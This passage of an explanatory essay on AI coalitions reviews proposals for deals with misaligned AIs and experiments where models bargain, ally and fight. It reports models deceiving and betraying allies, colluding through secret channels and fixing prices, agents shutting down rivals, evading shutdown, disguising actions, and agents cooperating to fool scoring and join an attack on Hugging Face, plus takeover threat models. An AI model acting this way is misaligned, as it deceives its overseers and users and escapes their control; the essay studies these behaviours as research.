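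AI systems would have trouble checking human promises. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* points out that an AI is very vulnerable because people control so much of what it sees. A developer could show it a fake contract, news report or bank balance. An AI that has often seen such fakes in tests has good reason to doubt a real offer.

Courts can enforce an ordinary contract between a person and an AI, but not a promise that neither will attack the other, because after an attack there might be nobody left to bring a lawsuit. Salib and Goldstein therefore rely on many small deals. Rights would also give AI systems something to lose, so courts could fine them or ban them from certain business. Salib and Goldstein propose using such penalties to stop AI systems from improving themselves without human oversight, buying weapons or gaining political influence. They would also deny AI systems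 broad rights to privacy and to copy themselves, partly because an AI that could easily coordinate with many copies of itself might no longer have a reason to cooperate with humans.

Fines deter an AI only while courts can collect them. AI systems might also want a legal order less than people do. The abstract of *The Rule of Law after the Anthropocene*, a 2024 lecture at the University of Oxford, argues that people need general rules because they have limited memories, show favouritism and find it hard to coordinate in large numbers. Agents without these weaknesses have less reason to value the rule of law. Still, an AI system slightly weaker than its peers might want courts for the same reason Agent 5 might want human allies.

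Rights could also make AI systems strong enough to ignore the law, since an AI that can earn money can buy computing power. Salib and Goldstein answer that rights matter only for systems that would otherwise attack immediately, so at worst, granting rights delays a conflict. The delay is less reassuring if the AI gains power faster than people do in the meantime. People who foresaw this would have a reason to attack early, as any declining power does.

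### Deals before AI is too strong

Other proposals apply before AI systems can take over. *Making deals with early schemers* proposes paying early misaligned systems to reveal their true goals and help prevent takeovers by later ones. An early system probably couldn't seize power itself, and both it and the developers would lose if a later system with different goals took over.

Evidence of a secret coalition would be one of the most useful things people could get from trading with an AI. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* gives the example of promising a retired AI resources later if it points out where copies of it had secretly worked together to sabotage safety research. People could check this evidence immediately, whereas they might not know for years whether an AI had kept a promise not to attempt a takeover.

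How much people would have to offer an AI to cooperate depends on its other options and how far it trusts them. Suppose the AI thinks a human promise has a 50% chance of being kept, and it gets nothing if the promise is broken or a takeover attempt fails. The table shows what share of all resources people would have to promise to make cooperation as attractive as attempting a takeover.

| AI's chance of a successful takeover | Share for a linear agent | Share for a square-root agent |
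|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4% | 0.16% |
| 10% | 20% | 4% |
| 30% | 60% | 36% |
| 60% | No share is enough | No share is enough |

An early AI system with a 2% chance of taking over would accept a fairly small payment not to try, especially if it dislikes risk. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* therefore suggests making AI systems risk-averse as an extra defence in case they turn out to have the wrong goals. This is close to Shulman's idea of systems whose demands take few resources to satisfy. But no promise of payment is enough once a takeover is more likely to succeed than people are to keep their word.

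Deals between developers and misaligned AIs may be possible only for a short time. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* warns that if AI improves very fast, developers might go almost directly from being able to control a system without a deal to facing one that wants more than they can offer. It also discusses who has the authority to make an offer. A small research group can't promise a share of humanity's future resources, and a developer could train its systems to refuse offers from anyone else. The essay suggests favouring deals that both sides can complete soon, which would need less trust and less authority. These small deals look more feasible than a large bargain over the future, but they would do less to protect people from a later coalition.

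### How people treat partners labelled as AI

People would also have to be willing to give AI systems reasonable terms. *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026) tested how people bargain with partners they think are AI. The analysis covered 2,234 people in the United States, who played in groups of three for ten rounds. In each round, a group had two minutes to divide 12 points, and any two players could agree on a division that left the third with nothing. All the players were people, but the screen labelled each opponent as human or AI, and players didn't know their own labels.

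In groups with both labels, players labelled AI earned about 18% less per round than those labelled human.

| Mixed groups | Labelled human | Labelled AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average earnings per round | £0.879 | £0.725 |
| Included in the final agreement | 88.2% | 83.5% |
| Average earnings when included | £0.996 | £0.873 |

Exclusion explains only about 29% of the gap. The rest came from worse terms for players who were included, and there was a gap even when all three players agreed to the deal. The gap began with the opening offers. Players labelled human who faced one opponent of each kind offered an average of 3.3 points to the one labelled human and 2.4 to the one labelled AI. Describing the AI as acting on a person's behalf made no clear difference.

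The experiment measures how people respond to an AI label. People made every decision, so it doesn't show how AI systems bargain or whether they would side with each other against people. The game was also simple, with small stakes, and people might behave differently after long experience with real AI partners.

Contract rights alone might not give AI systems much reason to cooperate with people if people didn't offer them good terms. A right to make contracts lets an AI enforce the deals it gets, but it doesn't guarantee good ones. A system that expected worse terms from people than from other AI systems would have one more reason to partner with those systems instead.

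## What do language models do in games of alliance and betrayal?

Every player in Godazgar and colleagues' bargaining game was a person, even when the screen indicated otherwise. In other experiments, language models do the bargaining. A program describes the rules and the state of play to each model in text, and the model replies with a move or a message to another player. These games are the closest thing to a test of coalition theory on real AI systems, although the stakes are imaginary and the experimenters chose the models' goals.

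### Alliances that have to end

Four game theorists, including Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik, invented the game So Long Sucker in 1950. Each of four players starts with seven chips of one colour. On each turn, a player starts a pile or adds a chip to one. When a chip lands on another of the same colour, the player with that colour takes the whole pile. Players can give each other chips and make any deals they like, but nothing enforces the deals. A player with no chips to play is out, and the last player holding chips wins.

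In So Long Sucker, a player whom the other three oppose won't last long, so everyone needs allies. But only one player can win, so even a loyal pair has to end in betrayal. The last two players can't stop fighting and split the prize, as two equally strong survivors can in Acemoglu and colleagues' model.

Apart Research's *Deception Scales* describes 146 games from January 2026 between four models: Google's Gemini 3 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 32B. Some games used fewer chips, which made them shorter. A three-chip game took about 17 turns and a seven-chip game about 55. These are the win rates of the two most successful models in games where players could talk:

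| Chips per player | GPT-OSS 120B | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 67% | 9% |
| 5 | 35% | 50% |
| 7 | 10% | 90% |

Some accounts of the project give a total of 162 games because they add 16 in which Gemini played against copies of itself. A later write-up, *We Made AI Play a 1950s Betrayal Game*, also gives less extreme seven-chip win rates of 70% for Gemini and 20% for GPT-OSS. It may have included games without conversation. Its seven-chip win rates for all four models are multiples of 10%, so they could come from as few as ten games. The reversal is large enough to take seriously, but the exact percentages aren't reliable.

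Gemini sometimes won the long games by offering to hold an ally's chips in what it called an "alliance bank". It promised to return them, then announced that the bank had closed. An ally that reasoned backwards from the end of the game would have refused, because Gemini could win only by eliminating it. Jandoc and Juarez's students made a similar mistake when they joined a stronger player against a third and then lost everything.

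The models could also write private notes, and the project found 107 cases in which a note contradicted what the model told the others. In one, Gemini told Yellow, the weak player, that they could both win, but wrote in its notes that it planned to join Blue in eliminating Yellow and then betray Blue. This is a clear example of a model choosing the weakest player as its first victim, but it is only one case.

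GPT-OSS never wrote a private note, but the notepad was optional, and a model can reason without using one. The lack of notes therefore doesn't prove the project's interpretation that the model made promises without keeping track of whether they were true.

### Failing to unite against the leader

From 19 January to 19 February 2026, the project let the public play games that each pitted one person against three AI opponents. People completed 605 games and won 535 of them, or 88.4%. If all four players had been equally good, people would have won about 25%.

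The AI players mostly attacked each other. When an AI player captured a pile and chose a victim, it chose another AI 86% of the time. Each had two AI opponents and one human opponent, so a player that chose at random, regardless of who was winning, would have picked an AI about 67% of the time if all three were available as targets. Three players who face a much stronger fourth should instead unite against it, as the weak players often did in Ke and colleagues' experiment when the strong player had 9 votes.

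The write-up concludes that AI deception works on other AIs but not yet on people. A simpler explanation is that the models played too badly to beat a competent person, whether or not their lies were convincing. People who tried the online version reported that some models repeated themselves, lost track of who held which chips, and said players were out when they were still in the game. One person won without negotiating.

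The people who finished were also a small minority, since players started about 6,000 sessions. The write-up argues that losing wasn't why people quit, because the human had been eliminated in only 20 of the 2,900 games that someone played for at least one turn and then abandoned. But that doesn't rule out losing as a reason, since players can see that they are losing long before they are eliminated.

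The write-up also suggests that going unnoticed helps a model win, because Qwen3 won most often against people and received only 3.9% of their attacks, compared with 51.1% for Kimi K2. However, people may have attacked Kimi K2 more because they faced it more often. The write-up's list of opposing teams has Kimi K2 in 528 games, including 207 where it was all three opponents, and Qwen3 in 95.

*Agent Island* (Murphy, 2026), a larger study, ran 999 games based on the television show *Survivor*, with 49 models playing seven to a game. In each of five rounds, the players talk privately in pairs, make a speech to the group and vote one player out. The five eliminated players then choose the winner from the last two. Betrayal can therefore hurt a player in a way it can't in So Long Sucker, because finalists need votes from players they may have helped to remove.

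OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the strongest model, won 68 of its 152 games (45%), when an average player would win one in seven. If players had removed the biggest threat first, it should often have gone out early. Its opponents may not have recognised the threat, because all players had anonymous names and had to judge each other's strength from what they said. A strong player may also be good at hiding its strength. In the examples from coalition theory, by contrast, everyone knows how powerful each agent is.

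### Leaving one group out

*Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026) tested majority rule more directly. Three copies of a model each represented a group and were told to get that group the best payoff. After they exchanged proposals, one copy chose a plan from a list and all three voted on it. If the vote failed, each group got a fallback payoff.

In the first experiment, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 played 12 games in which the groups' interests conflicted. Each list had eight plans, and exactly one was a compromise that made every group better off than the fallback. Ali ran each game twice under each voting rule. In one run the final proposer saw the others' messages, and in the other it saw only which plans they had named.

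| Result | Majority rule | Unanimity |
|---|---|---|
| A plan passed that made one group worse off | 15 | 0 |
| A plan passed that made every group better off | 0 | 2 |
| The vote failed | 9 | 22 |

The results under majority rule are what the theory of majority games would suggest, since a proposer needs only one other vote. Under unanimity, every group had a veto and nobody lost out, but the representatives usually missed a deal that would have helped them all, because in 22 of the 24 runs the proposer never put it to a vote.

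Ali looked into this with a newer model, Qwen3-Next-80B, in 60 games under unanimity. Each list now had two compromises, the fallback, and a plan that was best for the proposer but made one group worse off. The representative of that group could publicly request a plan before the proposer chose. These were the payoffs in one game:

| Plan | Proposer's group | Requester's group | Third group |
|---|---|---|---|
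| The plan requested | 51 | 58 | 60 |
| The plan offered | 77 | 33 | 71 |
| Another compromise | 57 | 47 | 50 |
| Fallback | 41 | 42 | 42 |

The proposer tried for 77 points, although it knew it needed all three votes. The requester would have lost 9, so it voted no, and the proposer's group got 41. The proposer could have had 57 by looking one step ahead to the vote.

In all 60 games, the representative at risk asked for a plan that would have helped everyone, but such a plan passed in only 6. A proposer picking at random would have offered such a plan half the time. When Ali added a count of how many groups would gain from each plan, the number of successful deals rose to 31. The payoffs already contained all of this information, so the model had been failing to use it.

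The same model made no voting errors, with or without the counts. Representatives approved all 37 offers that helped everyone, and the group that stood to lose vetoed each of the 83 harmful ones. So the model could tell what was good for its own group but usually didn't consider what the others would accept, whereas coalition theory assumes that agents can do both.

These games had one final offer, known payoffs and copies of a single model in every role. The groups also had equal votes, and the list of plans determined who would lose, so the results don't show whether models would rather leave out a weak party or a strong one.

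### Promises that nobody enforces

In *Cooperate to Compete*, O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran experiments at the University of California, Berkeley that gave players longer to build and break alliances. Their game is a simplified version of Risk, with four players and 12 territories. Each player has a secret objective to conquer two particular regions, and the first to complete their objective wins. Players see only the territories they hold or border. Once per turn, a player can open a private negotiation of up to eight messages, but deals aren't binding. Players can also help each other by placing troops on each other's territory.

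The researchers ran 1,136 games. In 82 of them, one person from a group of 40 students and staff played against three models. The researchers then replayed the same starting positions with only models, drawn from Gemini 3.1 Pro and Flash Lite, two versions of Grok 4.1 Fast, GPT-5.2 and GPT-4.1 Mini.

| | People | All six models | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games won | 41.5% | 22.0% | 44.6% |
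| Negotiations that ended in a deal | 73.5% | 94.0% | 96.0% |
| Promises of troops made, per deal | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Promises of troops received, per deal | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Agreements kept | 65.4% | 70.2% | 77.7% |

People were significantly less reliable partners than Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the gap between people and the six models together is small enough that it could be due to chance. The paper's summary, however, describes people as significantly less reliable than the models.

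People and models differed much more clearly in how they bargained. People left about a quarter of their negotiations without a deal and almost never promised troops, while the models agreed to nearly everything. Unlike the weak players in Ke and colleagues' experiment, the models seemed to trust unenforced promises, or were at least willing to agree to them.

Another model, GPT-5.2, read the AI players' private reasons and judged that they had been deceptive in 20% of negotiations overall, and in 31% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. Yet Gemini also kept more of its agreements than average, which is possible because a player can mislead a partner about its objective and still send the troops it promised. The human players gave no private reasons, so the researchers couldn't measure their deception in the same way.

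In a second set of experiments, the researchers changed one player's instructions and compared its results over 162 starting positions. With its original instructions, the player won 22.2% of the time.

| Change to one player | Games won | Agreements kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% | 70.6% |
| No negotiation | 12.3% | – |
| Always return to the same partner | 16.7% | 77.0% |
| Demand more favourable deals | 30.9% | 63.9% |
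| Seek more troops from others | 30.9% | 69.6% |
| Deceive when necessary | 32.7% | 62.2% |

Alliances were useful, since a player that couldn't negotiate won about half as often. A player that stuck with one partner kept more of its promises, which fits the theory that repeated dealings encourage cooperation. That player may have won less often, but the difference could be chance.

Deceiving the others helped a player, at least when only that player had been told to do it. If everyone did it, players might stop trusting each other and lose the benefits of negotiating. The figures for agreements cover whole games, so they don't show whether players break more promises as the end approaches, when reputation should matter least.

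Diplomacy, a much older game, also depends on alliances. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and a player who holds 18 wins. They negotiate in private and then submit their moves at the same time, so a player learns of a betrayal only when it happens. Meta's CICERO, which combined a language model with a separate planning system, competed successfully against people in 2022. O'Neill and colleagues chose a simpler game partly because they think success in Diplomacy depends more on planning moves than on managing alliances.

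*Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (Li, Ng and colleagues, 2025) studied what players say to each other, using a small model to label the messages in about 4,000 games between people. Players who discussed specific moves tended to gain more supply centres, as did players who built rapport. These links were weak. The correlation for discussing moves was 0.24, which accounts for about 6% of the variation in gains. Success may also lead to more of this talk, because players who are doing well have more to discuss.

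The researchers then had three small models write replies at 1,000 points in these games. The models used a different mix of tactics than people did, and were worst at matching people's use of reassurance and personal opinions. Further training on successful players' messages brought them closer to the human mix. But no model played a game from start to finish, so the study doesn't show whether sounding more human would win a model more allies or protect it from betrayal.

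### Accepting a secret alliance

In the games so far, players could ally whenever they liked. Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, tested whether a model would accept an offer to collude that it was free to refuse. They offered one of four players either a private channel to a partner of its choice or secret strategic hints for itself and that partner. They told the player that the tool was secret and unfair to the others. The chosen partner also had to agree.

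Ten of the twelve models accepted at least 98% of the time. The exceptions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen2.5-72B, refused every offer. But their answers changed when the researchers still called the tool private and exclusive, but no longer said that it was unfair:

| Model | Private channel | Secret hints |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, told it is unfair | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, neutral wording | 100% | 49% |
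| Qwen2.5-72B, told it is unfair | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, neutral wording | 58% | 90% |

Four newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, also accepted the neutral version after refusing the unfair one. Wording could make models more likely to refuse, too. When the offer raised ethical concerns, most of the larger models refused every time, and none accepted more than 16% of the time. So a model's refusal of an openly unfair alliance is weak evidence of what it would do if a partner described the same alliance more tactfully, as a partner that wanted its help surely would.

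Some models were poor at choosing partners. When offered the secret hints, GPT-4.1 chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a partner 97% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 95% of the time. Claude refused every invitation, so almost none of their alliances formed. The offers were independent, so the models had no chance to learn from earlier refusals. Still, their choices resemble the mistake of Ali's proposers, who chose what they wanted without considering whether others would agree.

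Zeng and Rudzicz had four much smaller models play two games to see what alliances do once they form. One was Liar's Bar, a bluffing game in which a player lays cards face down and says what they are. Only the next player can challenge the claim, and losing a challenge raises a player's risk of elimination. The allied players challenged 97.6% of the time before they had a private channel and 30.7% of the time afterwards, while their average score rose from about 10 points per game to 32. Nearly three quarters of their private messages included a promise not to challenge each other, and four fifths revealed the sender's cards.

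The partners largely kept these pacts, though nothing enforced them. The players met in a series of 50 games, and two partners could both do well over the series, so they had the kind of continuing relationship that So Long Sucker rules out. But it isn't clear that they kept the pacts for this reason. In the other version, the hints included an instruction for partners not to challenge each other, so only the private-channel version is evidence that models make such pacts on their own.

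### Favouring similar models

Gemini played So Long Sucker very differently against three copies of itself than against other models. In the 16 games against its copies, it never mentioned an alliance bank. The players talked about taking turns, using the word "rotation" 377 times. The project concluded that Gemini cooperates when it expects others to do the same and exploits them when it sees weakness.

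The project also pointed out that each copy won about a quarter of the games. Four identical players will win a quarter each on average however they behave, so this isn't evidence of cooperation. The change in language is better evidence, but it has at least two explanations. Gemini may have recognised that its opponents were too capable to fool. Or four copies of one model may have come up with the same idea and agreed to it when another copy proposed it, as the theory of cooperation through similar reasoning would suggest.

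Murphy found a weaker effect among different models from the same developer. When the two finalists came from different developers, an eliminated player was 8.3 percentage points more likely to vote for a finalist from its own developer than other voters were. The effect was 15.7 points for OpenAI's models. For Anthropic, Google and xAI, the estimates were also positive but could be due to chance.

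This may be because models with similar training write in similar ways and find each other's arguments more convincing. It probably isn't loyalty to a developer, since the players didn't know who had built whom, but it could still affect which alliances form. If two of the four systems that share the data centres came from the same developer, they might agree with each other slightly more easily than with the other two, even if their goals were no closer.

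### Groups that stay together

*Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* measures how often models settle into groups that no agent prefers to leave. Six agents, two for each of GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B, formed teams to answer questions. In each round, the agents indicated whether they preferred another team, and one could move. A run ended when no agent preferred to move or after 30 rounds.

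The researchers did 2,400 runs, 400 with each of six methods. The agents reached a stable arrangement in 41.8% of runs when asked directly for their preference, 58.4% when told to reason step by step, and 73.2% when the prompt took them through each team's skills, gaps and coordination costs. The researchers think the last method did better because it made the agents more consistent. The agents gave the same answer to a repeated question 86% of the time, up from 64%.

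But a stable arrangement wasn't necessarily a good one. In the study, a team's value is the average of its best scores in each of three skills, minus a coordination penalty of 0.15 × k^1.3 for k members. The members split this value equally. With the paper's skill scores, each agent would get between 0.51 and 0.57 by working alone, but no more than about 0.19 in any pair and even less in a larger team. So by the study's own formula, the only stable arrangement is for all six agents to work alone.

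The researchers tested stability by asking the agents whether they wanted to move, without checking their answers against the formula. The 73.2% therefore measures how settled the models' stated preferences were. The agents also shared a task and had no reason to lie, so the study provides little evidence about alliances between rivals. Its finding about consistency still matters, because an agent whose preferences change each time someone asks would be a difficult ally.

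### Whose goals were the models pursuing?

In most of these games, the experimenters gave the models their goals, so much of what the models did reflects their instructions. A model that betrays an ally in So Long Sucker is doing what the game requires. O'Neill and colleagues told players that only one could win and that deals were non-binding, and they named the negotiation tool "collude". When the researchers told one player to deceive others if necessary, its rate of deception rose from 21% to 83%.

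Not all of the deception comes from explicit instructions, though. The players that deceived others in 21% of negotiations had been told to win, but nobody had told them to lie. O'Neill and colleagues argue that an apparently harmless game can lead a model to deceive in ways it would refuse to if asked directly. If so, a model's refusals in ordinary conversation are a poor guide to how it will behave when it has something to win.

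Zeng and Rudzicz came closest to separating the two. They repeated their offers without telling the models to maximise their survival and points. GPT-4.1's acceptance of the secret hints fell from 100% to 14%, and DeepSeek-R1's to 24%, so the instruction to win seems to have been the main reason these models cheated. But GPT-4.1 still accepted the private channel every time, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and seven other models still accepted both the hints and the channel every time.

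That doesn't mean those models had their own goal of winning. They also accepted nearly every fair tool the researchers offered, so they may have been inclined to say yes to any offer. The offer also appeared to come from the game's designer, which could have made the tool look permitted. When the researchers removed that detail, GPT-4.1's acceptance of the channel fell from 100% to 52%. The theory of coalitions describes agents that already want something and could lose it, and none of these experiments put a model in that situation.

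Many of the models were also old by the time the results came out:

| Study | Models that played or bargained | Released |
|---|---|---|
| *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* | GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 70B | 2024 |
| Zeng and Rudzicz, full games | Four models of 7–8 billion parameters | 2024 |
| Ali | GPT-4.1, Qwen3-Next-80B | 2025 |
| Apart Research | Gemini 3 Flash and three open models | 2025 |
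| O'Neill and colleagues | Six, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2025 to early 2026 |
| Murphy | 49, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 | 2024 to spring 2026 |

None of these studies includes full games played by the leading models of late 2026. Some of the failures, such as ignoring an obvious veto or losing track of the chips, are of a kind that tends to disappear as models improve. In Murphy's rankings, Claude Opus 4.7 placed above 4.6, which placed above 4.5, and GPT-5.5 was well ahead of every earlier OpenAI model. The newest systems are therefore probably better at these games than the published results suggest, but nobody has shown whether they use that skill to build more stable alliances or to betray their partners more effectively.

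## What do AI agents do when their tasks conflict?

Unlike players in an alliance game, who know from the rules that they have rivals, agents doing ordinary work on shared computers may have to infer from missing files and broken programs that someone else wants a different result. In August 2026, Anthropic published a series of experiments that included agents in this position.

### Three agents and one program

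Researchers started three copies of one Claude model, each on its own simulated computer. A fourth machine held a Python program. The researchers told each copy to rewrite this program in a different language (Rust, Go or TypeScript) and put the new version into use. None of the copies knew about the others at first. The researchers watched each run for four hours and did 120 runs with each model.

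Each agent was following a similar instruction, but all the models quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. The agents shut down one another's programs and blocked one another's access, and some disguised what they were doing. Their attacks grew more aggressive over time. One agent, a copy of Mythos Preview, considered locking out the other two. It noted that this was "potentially harmful to real colleagues", but thought the alternative might be an endless fight that left the program unusable.

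These fights resemble the wars that Fearon traced to private information, because each agent knew only its own instructions. But the states in Fearon's account hide what they know because bluffing can get them better terms, while these agents had little to gain from hiding their instructions. A single message explaining those instructions might have cleared up the misunderstanding. The other agents would have had good reason to believe it, since they could see which language the sender was using.

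Agents can fail to pool what they know even when they share a goal. In another of Anthropic's experiments, groups of four agents had to choose between two options, for example when hiring someone. The facts all four members knew favoured the wrong option, but individual members had other facts that should have led the group to the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of other models 17% to 36%. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. So AI systems might come into conflict because an agent didn't mention a relevant fact, even if none of them was bluffing.

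### How the fights ended

Anthropic sorted the migration runs by how they ended. A run ended by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all three agreed on a way to stop. Some runs never settled. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6, two older models, ended by force or never settled. Runs with Opus 4.8 or the Mythos models usually settled within two hours, and 98% of the Mythos 5 runs ended in a truce.

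That figure makes Mythos 5 look more peaceful than it was, because Anthropic also counted a run as a truce if one agent had locked the others out and later let them back in. This happened in some runs with both Mythos models. Anthropic concludes that more capable models aren't necessarily better at coordinating and may use force sooner.

These reversals don't fit coalition theory well. An agent that has locked out both rivals has a decisive lead. If it cared only about its own migration, it would finish the migration instead of reopening the question. Either the agent also cared about something else, such as not harming colleagues, or it cared less about completing its task than its earlier attacks suggested.

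In many of the truces, the agents apologized in the notes attached to their code, removed their hostile programs, explained that their instructions conflicted and asked a human to step in. They could have made this sensible deal from the start. Only one version could replace the original program, but the agents could have kept all three on separate machines until somebody chose one.

In several runs, Mythos 5 agents settled the conflict themselves with a contest in which each language's version ran the same performance tests and the fastest won. In the example Anthropic describes, the Rust agent proposed tests that looked neutral but that it expected to win, and its private reasoning included a reminder to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". Rust won, and the other two agents gave up their migrations.

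A contest, like the lotteries in Fearon's examples, is one way to allocate something that can't be divided. Suppose each of three agents has a 30% chance of winning by force, with a 10% chance that nobody wins. A fair contest gives each a one-in-three chance, so all three should prefer it to fighting. But if the tests give Rust an 80% chance and the other two languages 10% each, the agents backing those languages should refuse. The losers in Anthropic's example accepted the contest and then kept to the result, although nothing bound them to it. They may have misjudged their chances or cared more about ending the dispute than about which language won.

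Their users might have seen it differently. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), a commentary on the study, points out that the agents' agreement dropped two of the three assignments. When agents call a truce and hand the question back to people, they protect the users in a way that fighting each other doesn't. The commentary also warns against using the study's figures to estimate how often such fights happen, because the researchers chose the conflicting tasks and gave the agents enough control over the machines to attack each other.

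### Fights that nobody planned

At least one similar fight has happened by accident. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes agents that were solving maths problems. A fault sometimes placed several of them in the same folder, where they shared files and a limit on how many requests they could make. Many shut down the agents they were sharing with and tried to avoid being shut down themselves. Some mistakenly thought that an automatic safeguard was reacting to particular words in their reasoning.

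This is closer to the case of the four systems that share the data centres. Solving one maths problem doesn't get in the way of solving another, so the agents' goals conflicted only because they needed the same limited resource, which they could have taken turns using.

Agents can also waste a shared resource without attacking anyone. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents managed queues of jobs on a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They were in effect playing a prisoner's dilemma, and they flooded the system with automatic requests, up to 30 a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs.

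*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) tested more ordinary conflicts, using four environments in which simulated users shared something, such as a budget or a group food order. The agents ran on models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba. In all four environments, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. Some agents overrode other users' requests or made unsupported claims about what other people wanted.

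The remedies suggest that the agents often didn't read their messages or didn't know whose request came first. When agents shared a budget, naming a leader and stating the priorities clearly improved the results. For group orders, making agents read their messages before ordering rescued more of the failed orders than running them again did. Reading the messages shouldn't have helped so much if the users' interests had been the only obstacle.

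Newer models sometimes avoid conflict by working separately. Anthropic had teams of 10 to 80 agents build a text-based game. In teams of 80, Sonnet 4.6 agents proposed 876 changes to the shared code and Opus 4.6 agents proposed 980, but few became part of the game, often because they conflicted with one another. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents got most of their changes accepted, but mainly by staying out of one another's files, which gave up much of what working together could have added. Only Sonnet 5 agents both worked on shared files and got most of their changes accepted.

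### Sellers that agreed not to compete

Anthropic's pricing experiment had the opposite result. Three to eight agents sold the same product, which cost each of them 10 wholesale, and each aimed to maximise its own profit. In the standard economic model of this situation, called Bertrand competition, customers buy from the cheapest seller, so sellers undercut one another until the price is about 10 and nobody makes a profit.

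When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately. In the first round, one wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate which parts of the market each would cover. By the third round, they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

Such an agreement can be worth keeping when the sellers compete repeatedly. Suppose 100 customers will each pay up to 15 for a product that costs 10 to supply, and the sellers agree to charge 15. Together they make a profit of 500 each round. A seller that charges slightly less gets nearly all of that profit for one round, but then the others cut their prices to 10 and nobody profits again.

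| Number of sellers | Profit each per round | Profit from undercutting once | Chance of another round needed to keep the deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 167 | Almost 500 | 67% |
| 5 | 100 | Almost 500 | 80% |
| 8 | 63 | Almost 500 | 88% |

So a cartel should be harder to hold together as it grows. Anthropic's agents agreed within three rounds. That is too early to tell whether they had worked out anything like this or had proposed the obvious thing and all agreed.

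The agents also matched prices to the penny when their only link was a public price list. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but the evidence is weaker. Full competition would also lead sellers with the same costs to charge the same price, about 10. Matching prices suggest collusion only if they stay well above cost, and Anthropic's account doesn't give the prices.

### Were these coalitions?

The sellers come close to the definition of a coalition, because they acted together and divided the gains, at their customers' expense. The migrating agents fit it less well. They had equal access to the machine, so any two could probably have overpowered the third, but Anthropic doesn't mention any such alliance. One reason may be that the prize couldn't be shared. Even if the Rust and Go agents had beaten the TypeScript agent, they would still have had to fight over which language to use.

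A deeper limitation of both experiments is that the agents were copies of one model, with goals that researchers had assigned a few minutes or hours earlier. The sellers in each market had the same instruction and the same costs, so they differed in little besides whose profit each pursued. A copy told to use Go may have been no more attached to Go than to Rust, which would explain why it gave up so gracefully. A system that had long pursued its own goal might fight and bargain harder for it.

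### Agents that gave up their own chances

In July 2026, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents separate tasks from a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, which they were supposed to work on alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on the company Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the records with OpenAI's permission and report their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research.

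Many of the agents had tasks that couldn't be done in the permitted way, and wanted to find out how to fool the automatic scoring. Some agreed to experiments that could end their own run but might tell the others something useful. One agent that approved such an experiment told a volunteer to go ahead only if it would accept "permadeath". Another agent promised to take part, then tried to put it off for two hours. A third urged it to keep its promise because the result would "save hundreds". In its reasoning, the reluctant agent mentioned both its wish to keep its remaining time and the fairness of keeping its word, and it apparently went ahead.

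We wouldn't expect self-interested agents to do this. Suppose an agent has a 20% chance of passing its own task if it carries on and none if it volunteers. The experiment would raise the chance of passing by one percentage point for each of 100 other agents. On average, the volunteer would lose 0.2 passes and the others would gain one in total. An agent that cares only about its own score should wait for another to volunteer. Yet Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that agents were trying to free-ride, and many shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks.

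But the sacrifices were often smaller than they look. Many agents believed they had already disqualified themselves by seeing an answer they had obtained in a forbidden way. In the example, such an agent would put its own chance at zero, so it would lose nothing by volunteering. One agent with a lot of time left hesitated until others urged it on, then reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." This belief seems to have been wrong, because OpenAI's scoring didn't include the check these agents feared. Some of them may have given up a pass they could have had. Unlike the misreading that led the migrating agents to fight, this one made agents more willing to help.

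Other agents did put themselves first. One agent had been the first to suggest a type of risky experiment, but it removed its own version minutes before finishing because it judged the risk to its task too high for what the others would learn. An AI analysis of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour found that 97 wanted information about the scoring or access to it, while 21 mentioned helping or repaying others. An agent could have more than one motive, and the investigators didn't have time to check the AI's labels closely.

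The agents also had nothing to divide, since one agent's passing didn't lower another's score and a good way to cheat could help them all. This explains how hundreds could cooperate without discussing shares. It also makes their generosity weak evidence of what the four systems would do with a limited supply of computing power.

Even so, the agents ran into some of the problems the theory predicts. They set up rules that let one agent reserve shared equipment or veto a plan, but some agents ignored them. One announced a risky plan and allowed only about 40 seconds for objections. After an agent accidentally posted under another's name, at least 19 agents began publishing digital keys so that others could check who had written a message. The keys partly solve the problem of keeping a reputation when anyone can use any name, although one agent trusted a signature without checking it.

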